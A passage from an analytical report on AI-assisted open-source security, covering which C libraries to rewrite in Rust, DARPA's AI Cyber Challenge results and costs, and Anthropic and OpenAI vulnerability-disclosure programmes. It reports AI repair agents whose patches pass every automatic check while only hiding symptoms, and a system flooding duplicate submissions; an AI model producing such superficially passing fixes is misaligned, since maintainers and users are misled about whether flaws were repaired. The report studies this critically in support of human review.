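The Open Source Security Foundation announced Alpha-Omega in 2022 as a programme with two lists of projects. Alpha would work closely with the maintainers of a small number of the most critical projects, which experts would choose with the help of usage data. Omega would run automated analysis across at least 10,000 widely used projects. This division makes sense because Alpha is limited by people's time and Omega by computing. Automated translation would make a rewriting programme more like Omega, but someone would still have to review each finished library and persuade people to use it, which takes the kind of personal attention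 that Alpha provides.

### Neglected libraries are harder to translate safely

Bradley and Sastry would prioritise libraries with few resources and good tests. These requirements conflict, because tests take time to write and neglected libraries have had little of it. The conflict also affected DARPA's competition, where the organisers did not score five challenges because they had provided no harnesses for them. Two of the five came from FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, a network library for similar hardware. The people who selected these projects had considered them important enough to include.

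Van Deursen, a software engineering researcher, describes a similar divide in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, his response to a Microsoft engineer's plan to translate the company's code automatically. He expects Microsoft to start from a relatively good position because it already has extensive automated tests, but he does not expect the plan to help the old code that runs taxes, payments and social security.

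Engineers can partly get around a shortage of tests with differential testing, in which they run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Nobody has to write down the expected answers, because the old library supplies them. Someone still has to produce inputs that reach its rarely used features, and the comparison treats the old library's mistakes as correct. Comparison is easy for a program that unpacks compressed files, which should always produce the same output from the same file. It is harder for a network server, whose behaviour may depend on its settings, earlier messages and timing.

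To show the effect of the conflict, the table scores OpenSSL, dnsmasq and xz, a compression library found in most Linux distributions, from 0 to 2 on each criterion. A 2 means the software is a strong candidate on that criterion. The counts of lines and harnesses come from Zhang and colleagues, and the scores are rough judgements.

| Criterion | OpenSSL | dnsmasq | xz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide dependence | 2: encrypts connections for much of the web | 2: in most Linux distributions and many home routers | 2: in most Linux distributions |
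| Few resources | 0: paid developers since Heartbleed | 2: one main maintainer | 2: one long-time maintainer |
| Security importance | 2: handles secret keys and network data | 2: handles network data | 1: reads files but does not listen on a network |
| Tests | 2: 30 harnesses | 1: maintainer asks volunteers to try new versions | 2: four harnesses, and output is easy to compare |
| Ease of translation | 0: 909,000 lines | 2: small program | 2: 41,000 lines |
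| Total | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Such a list goes out of date quickly. OpenSSL, for example, would have scored 8 in 2014, when it had five core developers. Dnsmasq and xz tie, so the order depends on what the organisation wants from its first projects. Xz would better show that the method works, because engineers could check the result thoroughly. Rewriting dnsmasq would remove more risk, but a mistake in the translation would be harder to catch. In May 2026, dnsmasq's maintainer, Simon Kelley, urged members of the project's mailing list to test a new version, according to Help Net Security's *Six new dnsmasq vulnerabilities open the door to DNS cache poisoning* (2026). Volunteers who run the program in their own networks catch problems that automated tests miss, but they cannot try every combination of settings.

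Xz also shows that the criteria leave out the risk of a malicious contributor. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a contributor had spent years winning the trust of the library's overworked maintainer and had then hidden a backdoor in it. A Rust version would have been just as open to that attack. Xz has little support, which makes it a good candidate for a rewrite but is also a reason to pay for a second maintainer, whatever the language.

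The sensible response to the conflict is to pay for tests first. DARPA's organisers did something similar when they had more projects added to OSS-Fuzz. Good tests are useful even if the translation never happens, because maintainers can use them to check AI-written repairs to the old code.

### How far would 100 million lines go?

The 14 C projects in DARPA's scored challenges contain about 8.4 million lines, excluding comments and blank lines. The Great Refactor's target is about twelve times that. It equals roughly 110 copies of OpenSSL, or 450 libraries of about 220,000 lines each, the median size among those 14 projects. That is still a small part of all old C code, which Larsen calls a "multi-billion line problem".

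Measuring progress in lines of code works against the criteria. Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, has 4.9 million lines, more than the other 13 C projects combined. Translating it would count as much toward the target as translating about 120 libraries the size of xz. An organisation that had to report progress in lines would be tempted to take on a few very large codebases, although Bradley and Sastry's argument is mostly about small libraries that many products share. A target based on how many devices or products use the new code would fit the purpose better but would be harder to measure.

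### The case for leaving old code alone

Adrià Garriga, an AI safety researcher, objects that most of this translation would be a mistake because old code contains years of fixes. Many are small corrections for unusual inputs or for mistakes that users reported long ago, and the reasons for them are often recorded only in the code. A translator who does not understand a fix may drop it and bring back the problem it solved.

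These corrections can be obscure even to the people who make them. Exim's developers fixed CVE-2019-10149 in a version they released in February 2019 without realising that it was a security flaw. Because nobody had marked the change as urgent, most operating systems still shipped the vulnerable code when Qualys recognised the danger in May. Someone translating the code could not be expected to know what the fix prevented either, and a test for it would exist only by luck.

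The best evidence on Garriga's side is that Google cut memory errors from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities without rewriting most of the old code. Its developers wrote a growing share of new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and changed the existing C and C++ mainly to fix bugs. In 2024 most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages.

Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new and recently changed code. People find and fix them over time, so unchanged code becomes safer as it ages. A study of open-source projects by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which Google cites, found that vulnerability lifetimes follow an exponential distribution. If the average lifetime is *L* years, a fraction e^(−*t*/*L*) of the original flaws remains after *t* years. Google uses an average of 2.5 years for its own software, so five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about 14%,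 of its original flaws, and its flaw density is 7.4 times lower than that of new code. The lifetimes in the open-source study are longer and give a factor of 3.4, which corresponds to an average of about four years.

Google then simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years while its developers take ten years to switch to memory-safe languages for new code. In the simulation, the number of memory flaws fell sharply even though the amount of memory-unsafe code was still growing, because most of that code was getting older. The number of memory flaws in Android fell faster than the simulation predicted. Google thinks its other work on making the C and C++ code safer may explain the difference.

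Two of the Great Refactor's four examples fit this account. Heartbleed was in a feature that OpenSSL's developers had released only two years before the bug was found. Exim became vulnerable by default in April 2016, when its developers turned on a feature that had previously been experimental. The BlueZ flaw fits less well because it affected kernel versions back to 2.6.32, from December 2009, and went unfixed for almost eight years.

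Google concluded that it did not need to discard or rewrite all its memory-unsafe code. It recommends spending on interoperability, which means making it easy and safe for new Rust code to work with old C++, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for this purpose. Bradley and Sastry rightly cite Android's record as proof that Rust brings security benefits, but Google achieved those benefits while leaving its old code in place, rather than translating it as they propose.

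### Replies to the objection

Google's finding applies less well to neglected libraries, mainly because code gets safer with age only if people look for flaws and fix them. Android and Chrome belong to a company with large security teams, but few people may have checked a library maintained by one volunteer. The measured lifetimes also cover only flaws that somebody eventually found. A flaw still hidden after twenty years isn't counted, so the average understates how long flaws last.

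In May 2026, Kelley released fixes for six serious vulnerabilities in dnsmasq. He wrote that all six were long-standing and affected nearly every version that was not ancient (Dulaunoy, 2026, *Dnsmasq-discuss Security*). The worst was a heap buffer overflow that could give a local user full administrator rights. Kelley, who has maintained the program for 25 years, attributed the discoveries to "a revolution in AI-based security research" (Reinhardt, *Six new bugs hit dnsmasq, the DNS daemon in every Linux router*). Dnsmasq had been the subject of a well-publicised security investigation in 2017, so its code had not been ignored.

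The CERT Coordination Center helps researchers and software makers disclose vulnerabilities. In its official notice on the six flaws, Cullen and Jaconski credit four people with reporting the same heap overflow, CVE-2026-2291. If several researchers found one old bug at about the same time, criminals with similar tools could probably have found it too. Old flaws were relatively safe when finding them took rare skill and a lot of patience, but AI removes much of that protection.

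These discoveries support searching old code more strongly than translating it. Kelley had fixes for all six ready on the day of the announcement, and the program otherwise behaved as before. A Rust version would have prevented the heap overflows, but perhaps not the input validation flaws also mentioned in the overview that Openwall (2026) reproduces. Rewriting is better only if the flaws that remain after the search outweigh the mistakes that translation introduces.

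A rough calculation suggests that many flaws could remain in old C code. If new C code starts at Android's historical density of about 1,000 memory flaws per million lines, then on Google's figures about 135 to 295 are left after five years. That is still hundreds of times the 0.2 per million that Vander Stoep estimates for Android's Rust, and the C code would have to go unchanged for 21 to 35 years to become as safe. The estimate extends the decay curve far beyond the period anyone has measured. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw in code that Google's engineers wrote, and AI translations may have more flaws. Even so, the gap is wide enough that age alone is a poor reason to trust C code that attackers can reach.

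Searching for vulnerabilities also has limits. Google (2024) reports that OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects by October 2024. The company still considers detection insufficient by itself, because researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in code that has already been extensively fuzzed. AI models may find vulnerabilities that fuzzers miss, but they may also leave some for newer models to find.

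Google has the best evidence against rewriting old code wholesale, but it still considers rewriting worthwhile for code that reads untrusted data. Vander Stoep reports that Chromium's developers replaced their parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, which can handle data from the web and still follow the Rule of Two. These old components are in one of the three domains that Bradley and Sastry put first.

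Maintainers may also refuse a rewrite. In *Imposing memory security in C* (2025), a talk at FOSDEM, an annual open-source conference in Brussels, the maintainer of a roughly 25-year-old C project explains why they refuse to rewrite it in Rust despite many requests. Someone else could translate the code without the maintainer's help, but would then have to maintain the result and persuade users to switch.

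Garriga's preferred alternative, Fil-C, would keep the old code and its fixes. Fil-C is a compiler that makes C programs memory-safe by storing hidden information about which memory each pointer may use and stopping the program if it goes outside those bounds. Developers recompile the existing source, usually with few changes, so there is no translation to check. The compiled programs run more slowly, however. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes the extra storage and the extra steps that some pointer operations need, and reports that the compiler's creator hopes to reduce the overhead over time. That overhead may be acceptable in a mail server but not in a video decoder or a small device with little memory. An attacker can also still knock a program offline by triggering a memory error that halts it, as can happen with Rust programs when a bounds check fails.

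The strongest candidates for a rewrite are therefore the libraries that read untrusted data outside a sandbox, need more speed than Fil-C allows and continue to yield memory flaws after a thorough AI search. Searching a library costs much less than translating it, so the organisation could search every candidate first and use the results to set the order. Nobody has yet shown that the libraries meeting all three criteria would total anywhere near 100 million lines.

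## What did the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge show?

The AI Cyber Challenge is the largest public test so far of whether AI can find and repair flaws in open-source code without human help. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. ARPA-H committed $20 million to prizes and to putting the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) used simplified programs, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams worked on real projects and could use large language models.

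Forty-two teams entered. In the semifinal in August 2024, their systems searched altered copies of five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. They found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). Each of the seven finalists received $2 million to improve its system for the final in August 2025, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that was one of the finalists.

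### The rules of the final

Each team in the final had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI models. The final lasted about 143 hours, and no team could touch its system during that time. *PatchIsland* (2026), Team Atlanta's paper about its repair software, warns that one failure could stop a system for good.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of 24 projects. Most were new variations on past vulnerabilities, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. The 48 scored challenges consisted of 16 full scans and 32 delta scans. In a full scan, a system had 12 hours to search an entire codebase, as developers might before a release. In a delta scan, it had six hours to check one batch of changes. The organisers also sent the systems 13 reports in the style of static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it. Five were false alarms, which the systems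 had to identify.

Patches earned the most points, up to 6 each, compared with up to 2 for a proof of vulnerability and up to 1 for a correct verdict on a report. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. Teams could also pair a proof with a patch by claiming that both concerned the same flaw. A correct pairing added half the combined value of the proof and patch, and a wrong one subtracted the same amount. A team that immediately found a flaw, patched it and paired the two submissions could earn 12 points, compared with 2 for only finding it. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers based these weights on how much developer time each submission would save or waste.

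The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy and about 6% of its points at 50%. A patch that stopped the attack but failed the project's functional tests did not lower *r*, because the organisers reasoned that a system might not have access to all the tests and that the project's own checks would catch such a patch. These rules encouraged teams to experiment, but a maintainer would be far less forgiving and would probably stop reading the patches if half of them were wrong.

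### How a system gets from source code to a patch

Heartbleed, the OpenSSL bug in which the code used a message's stated length without checking it, can illustrate the steps. A cyber reasoning system first builds the project with its fuzzing harnesses and a memory checker. Fuzzers then alter valid inputs at random. Eventually one would produce a heartbeat message with a stated length greater than its actual length, and the checker would halt OpenSSL as it read past the end. That message is the proof of vulnerability, because anyone can resend it to reproduce the failure.

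A fuzzer's random changes rarely produce valid input for programs with strict formats. If a program first decompresses its input, almost every altered file fails at that stage. Six of the seven teams therefore had a language model read the code and generate better starting inputs, usually by writing a short Python script. Five teams also had models write attacks directly. The model studied suspicious code, worked out what input would reach it and tried to make it fail, using a debugger or a record of which lines had run. The fuzzers could then use failed attempts as starting inputs.

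One flaw can make a program crash in thousands of ways, so the systems group crashes by apparent cause. A model then reads the crash report and the surrounding code, explains what went wrong and writes a patch. The systems rebuild the program and rerun the input that caused the crash, and six of the seven also run the project's tests. If anything fails, most systems have the model analyse the failure before it tries again.

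A careless patch for Heartbleed might reject only the exact length used in the proof. It would pass the replay and leave the bug in place. To catch such patches, the organisers tested each one against all the teams' proofs for that flaw, as well as their own.

### Three ways to divide the work

Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, ran several independent methods for each task. Its system, Atlantis, had multiple bug-finding modules, which shared their inputs, and eight repair agents with different designs. It accepted the first patch that passed its checks. Running several methods is expensive, but when one fails on an unusual project, another may succeed.

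Trail of Bits gave language models narrower jobs. Its engineers broke each challenge into predetermined steps, used conventional tools where those were good enough, and avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Four agents in its system, Buttercup, worked in sequence to diagnose the flaw, choose a strategy, write the patch and learn from failures.

Theori, a company with researchers in the US and South Korea, relied most heavily on the models. Its system, RoboDuck, listed suspected bugs and ranked them partly by the model's confidence, measured from its output probabilities. Agents then tried to prove and repair each one. RoboDuck could also submit a patch for a bug it had failed to trigger. This allowed it to fix flaws that are easy to see but difficult to exploit, at the risk of changing code that was correct. Theori's team leader said the system would still work without its non-AI parts,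 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7.

### How many planted flaws did the systems find?

DARPA has published two sets of results. At the award ceremony, its programme manager, Andrew Carney, reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the teams had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86% and 68%. According to an editor's note, the competition's administrator later put the number of planted flaws at 63, which yields the higher percentages from the same 54 found and 43 patched.

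The note does not explain the change, but the challenge counts suggest a reason. Carney's slides list 53 challenges from 28 projects. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges from 24 projects, with 63 flaws, because they leave out the five challenges without harnesses. One of those five used OpenSSL, which also appeared in a scored challenge, and the other four came from four projects not otherwise counted, so adding them back gives Carney's totals. The seven missing flaws were therefore very probably in those five challenges. The higher percentages are right for the scored contest, but the lower ones may be closer to what a programme would achieve on neglected libraries, many of which also lack harnesses.

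DARPA's corrected text still mistakenly says that the teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". They patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found.

These results also combine the work of seven systems. Based on Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures, Team Atlanta's winning system alone found at most 43 of the 63 flaws (68%) and patched at most 31 (49%). Someone who ran that system unattended should expect results closer to those.

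DARPA's figure of 54 million lines of code evidently counts the same code repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues counted about 9.6 million lines in the 24 projects. Half of those are in Wireshark, which appeared in seven challenges.

The share of flaws found rose from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final, which DARPA presents as technical progress. Some of the rise surely was progress, since the teams had another year and better models. But according to a recap of the contest by lkmidas (2025), the organisers also used different projects in the final, gave each team a large budget of its own, and dropped the Linux kernel.

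### How much did AI add to ordinary fuzzing?

Zhang and colleagues found that conventional fuzzers running in parallel could detect 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The organisers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find so that they could test whether systems could repair them and tell them apart. Of the 54 flaws that the contestants' systems found, the parallel fuzzers missed 22. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of these 22. One team, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, used only standard fuzzers and language models, and solved several flaws that the fuzzers alone could not.

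The models were good at producing inputs with complicated structure, such as a PDF file with an embedded form. They could also work backwards through a transformation. For example, if the vulnerable code ran only after the program had decoded a web address, they could encode the attack so that decoding produced the right input. They failed on two flaws in curl, a program for transferring data, where reaching the faulty code required encryption or similar arithmetic that the models kept getting wrong.

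Fifteen of the 22 came from delta scans, in which the system knew which lines had just changed. The contest had 30 planted flaws in delta scans and 33 in full scans, so the systems went beyond fuzzing on half of the flaws in delta scans and about a fifth of those in full scans. A system scanning a library that nobody has touched for years has no recent change to look at. The contest is therefore better evidence that AI can stop new flaws from entering a project than that it can remove old ones.

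### Why reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more than the runner-up, mainly because its system kept working. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped gaining ground partway through. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was a Wireshark challenge, though they cannot be certain because the teams sent the organisers only part of their logs. Building the challenge's 47 harnesses once took up 20.9 gigabytes, so a system that built the program many times needed about a terabyte of disk space.

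Other failures were just as mundane. Lacrosse had submitted more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw by the time its main server ran out of memory, and the server never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points than Trail of Bits for finding flaws, but lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission code. Even Atlantis failed without any warning on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

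A person could have solved many of these problems by restarting a server or adding a disk, so the ban on human help made the systems look less capable than they would be in ordinary use. But the failures are a useful warning for a programme covering hundreds of libraries, because each library has its own build process and some will break the tools. Engineers would have to budget for fixing these breakages as well as for AI.

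### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

A patch can stop the known attack and pass all the project's tests without correctly repairing the flaw. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to two simpler repair agents, one of them taken from Team Atlanta's system. Security experts then reviewed the patches that had passed all the automatic checks, and judged 20 of 53 from one agent (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%) to be wrong. Excluding those patches lowered the share of flaws repaired from 84% to 52% for the first agent and from 90% to 49% for the second.

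Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom. For example, when a crafted file sent a program into an endless loop, an agent would often cap the number of repetitions without fixing the faulty logic. Others repaired one path to the bug but missed another. In libavif, an image library, a patch removed the memory error but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colours, because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels. In Wireshark, patches relied on the length stated in a packet instead of the length the program had verified, which is the mistake that caused Heartbleed.

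Better automatic checks would catch some of these errors. For example, engineers could run the old and patched versions of libavif on ordinary images and compare the pixels. But they can't use this comparison to determine what a program should do with an input that used to crash it, which is the case a security patch is meant to change, so somebody who knows the project has to decide.

The contestants' systems were usually more careful than the two simpler agents, and they repaired 16 flaws that neither agent could. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program again or had a second model criticise the patch. The table's figures come from Zhang and colleagues, except for the number of accurate patches and the last column, which are calculated from those figures.

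| Team | Score | Accurate patches, of those counted | Patch accuracy | Computing and AI spending | Spending per accurate patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | 83.8% | $103,300 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | 79.2% | $39,600 | $2,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | 31.7% | $31,800 | $1,600 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | 23.3% | $75,400 | $5,400 |
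| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | 100% | $57,800 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | 75.0% | $39,800 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | 33.3% | $7,800 | $7,800 |

Theori's 31.7% probably reflects duplicate patches as well as faulty ones. The rules counted a working patch as inaccurate if other patches already covered the same flaw, and Theori's system seems to have submitted bursts of near-duplicates on one or two challenges. Without the accuracy penalty, Theori would have finished second. The percentages can also overstate patch quality, because they leave out patches that broke the project's functional tests and because the scoring relied on tests, which miss the kind of error that the reviewers found. Team Atlanta's 83.8% is therefore not directly comparable with the 54% and 62% that the simpler agents achieved under human review.

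Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond those two agents. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a hand review of 630 AI-generated patches by the researchers who turned the contest systems into a common framework, OSS-CRS. They found that 20–40% of the patches were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Choosing among patches from several systems matched or beat the best single system but did not remove the errors. Diecks concludes that a person has to review the patches, and both sets of results support that conclusion.

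### Eighteen real flaws, or twenty-seven

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C code and 12 in Java, according to DARPA. The teams supplied patches for 11 of the Java flaws, as CyberScoop also reported. The maintainers of one C project had meanwhile found and fixed one of the C flaws themselves.

DARPA reports similar success with planted flaws in both languages, but the autonomous systems patched none of the six real flaws in C. Six flaws are too few to show that the systems could not repair real C code. Still, the missing patches matter because most of the hardening proposals are about C.

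Other counts of the real flaws are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges security reviews, had specialists check the findings before anyone contacted the maintainers, and the specialists reproduced 27. The totals depend partly on when two crashes count as one flaw, and many of the flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list are crashes in a single Java library, pdfbox.

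Maintainers did not consider some of these findings security flaws. *Hack to the Future*, Woeste's account of OSTIF's work, explains that Apache POI's documentation already warns users to expect any type of exception when they process documents, so a file that merely causes one is not a vulnerability. Developers had already fixed other bugs by the time the specialists reproduced them. In most of the Java entries on the list, a program runs out of memory or stack space, which can halt a service but rarely lets an attacker take it over. Two of the ten C entries are buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark. The systems did find real bugs in widely used software within a few days, but DARPA and the press called them "18 zero-days" (flaws unknown to the developers), which makes most of them sound more dangerous than they were.

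### What did each repair cost?

DARPA's most quoted figure is $152, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gives as the average cost of finding and patching a vulnerability. Carney's slides instead define it as the cost per successful task, where a task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a report or a pairing. A team that found and repaired one flaw could therefore complete three tasks.

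Even on that definition, the $152 figure is hard to reproduce. According to the slides, the seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and AI. At $152 per task, that implies about 2,360 successful tasks, but Zhang and colleagues' figures include only about 430 accurate submissions. DARPA has not published its calculation. It may have counted duplicates, such as Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs for one flaw, or left out part of the spending.

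Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, more than fifty times the quoted figure. This somewhat overstates what the technology would cost to run, because seven systems searched the same code and repaired many of the same flaws. A programme would normally run one system, or a few that shared their results, so the table's figures of $1,600–3,300 per accurate patch for the top three teams are a better guide to running costs.

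None of these amounts include labor. Engineers spent two years building the systems, and the contest had $30.5 million in prize money. Development is mostly a one-time expense, and the teams have since released their systems as open-source software. Review is a recurring expense because somebody has to read every patch. Even so, a few thousand dollars for a proposed repair is cheap for work that would otherwise need a security specialist. Carney compared the cost with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Those rewards normally cover only the report, not a repair.

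### What the teams did next

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, to finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data-storage program Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, and left $570,000 unspent.

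The teams kept looking for flaws after the contest, without prizes. The team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain lists 62 flaws in 26 projects in FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and the projects have patched 36, a better record than for the real flaws found in the contest. Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and nine of the flaws have been fixed, according to Woeste. These figures come from the teams or their partners, but anyone can check a fix in a project's public code.

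Hospitals, utilities and their suppliers have been slower to take part. DARPA introduced the teams to operators of critical infrastructure, and Theori signed agreements with fewer than five. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some organisations did not understand how the systems would work in their environment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with the US health department, in a project that examined medical devices and led to many repairs. But it had to build an entirely new system, because the software in these devices often comes as machine code without the source.

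The contest systems also needed work before anyone else could use them. Diecks writes that many depended on the contest's infrastructure, and OSS-CRS is an attempt to let them run elsewhere. The systems produced reports for a scoring program, so the teams had to make them readable to people.

### Is the contest a precedent for mass hardening?

The contest is a good precedent for *Operation Patchlight*. The finalists have now used AI to search real projects and write patches for them, which is the work IFP wants non-profits to do. The contest also showed how a public body can arrange that work with others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for their models, the finalists released their systems as open-source software, and OSTIF's specialists checked the findings before they reached the maintainers. The unspent prize money suggests the supply of AI is not the only limit on this work,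 although DARPA's cap on payments for each project may have discouraged teams from looking further.

The challenge provides much less direct evidence for *The Great Refactor*, because no team translated any code and a repaired C program remains in C. The results on wrong patches should still worry anyone who plans to translate libraries with AI. Experts rejected more than a third of the two simpler agents' patches after every automatic check had passed, and most patches change only a few lines, whereas a translation replaces every line. Engineers can check a translated library far more thoroughly than a patch by comparing it with the original, since most of its behaviour should stay the same, but they would be relying on that comparison for a much larger change.

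The contest was also easier than mass hardening in ways the percentages don't show. Every scored project had harnesses. The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could calculate how many the systems missed, which nobody can do directly for an ordinary library. Some flaws were artificial, including a few obvious backdoors that an agent could fix by deleting them.

The finalists used models from 2025 or earlier, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. More capable models have appeared since, so the share of flaws found is best read as a minimum for current systems. It is less clear whether newer models have solved the problem of wrong patches, because even a model that analyses code well may lack information about what a project's developers intended.

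The contest also didn't require anyone to accept the patches, which earned points by passing the organisers' tests. A patch to a real project protects users only after a maintainer has read it, agreed with it and released a new version.

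## Can maintainers keep up with the flaws that AI finds?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used AI to search widely used open-source projects for flaws on a larger scale than DARPA's finalists had, and sent what they found to the maintainers. Their programmes are the best test so far of whether finding and fixing flaws can harden code in bulk. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own counts, which show AI finding flaws many times faster than maintainers fix them.

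### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public without stronger safeguards. About 50 organisations got access to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, including operators in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

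Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. These organisations employ engineers who can repair their own code. Anthropic itself also searches open-source code, and had covered more than 1,000 projects by May. That work is the better test of bulk hardening because other people have to fix the flaws Anthropic finds.

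The model first lists candidates, each a crash or a suspected vulnerability. Anthropic passes some candidates to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. It sends others straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. The maintainer then decides whether the flaw matters, writes or accepts a patch, and releases it.

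Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), a maintainer normally has 90 days before the company makes a flaw public, and can get 14 more if a fix is under way. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to update. For a critical flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days. Anthropic includes a draft patch when its tools produce one, and aims to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

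### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic publishes its totals on a dashboard, where the stages are easy to confuse. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, that "disclosed" there means reported to maintainers, not made public. The table compares the figures for 22 May with those Anthropic (2026) gave for 2 November. The May count of confirmed flaws comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

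| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that reviewers confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

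Most of the flaws that the model reports are real. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them. But Anthropic's definition of a confirmed flaw includes both duplicates of known bugs and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so the share of reports that need action is lower.

The model is less reliable at judging severity. As of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 candidates that it rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to deserve one of those ratings, so more than a third were false or less severe than rated. A maintainer who relied on the model's ratings would fix some flaws in the wrong order.

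Flaws also pile up before they are reported to maintainers. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws but had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports. That left up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws waiting to be reported, though some were duplicates. Roughly 28,000 more candidates had received neither an outside review nor a direct report. Anthropic blames limited capacity and says human review determines the pace.

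Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, which means only that they had replied. The true totals are also uncertain. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of November's totals are lower than October's because the company found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them.

Outsiders can check little about the flaws Anthropic has found until it publishes the details. Nearly three weeks after the dashboard opened, VulnCheck, a security company, found only 27 fixed flaws listed, although Anthropic had announced 88 security advisories. Anthropic does publish a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Once the details are public, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them since publishing it, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

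### Why patches lag

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported: many reports were still inside the 90-day window, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had too much to do. The first reason explains much less of the gap in the November figures, because the window for every flaw reported by 22 May had closed by early September, even with the extension. Even if all 629 known patches had fixed flaws from that group, 61% of its 1,596 reports would still have no known patch, though some of those reports were duplicates or false alarms and some fixes went unnoticed.

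Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws that already have patches, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

Most projects have few people to share the work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Yet a single project can receive hundreds of findings. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that by August the company had found more than 400 flaws in the kernel of one popular operating system and was working with others to report and repair them.

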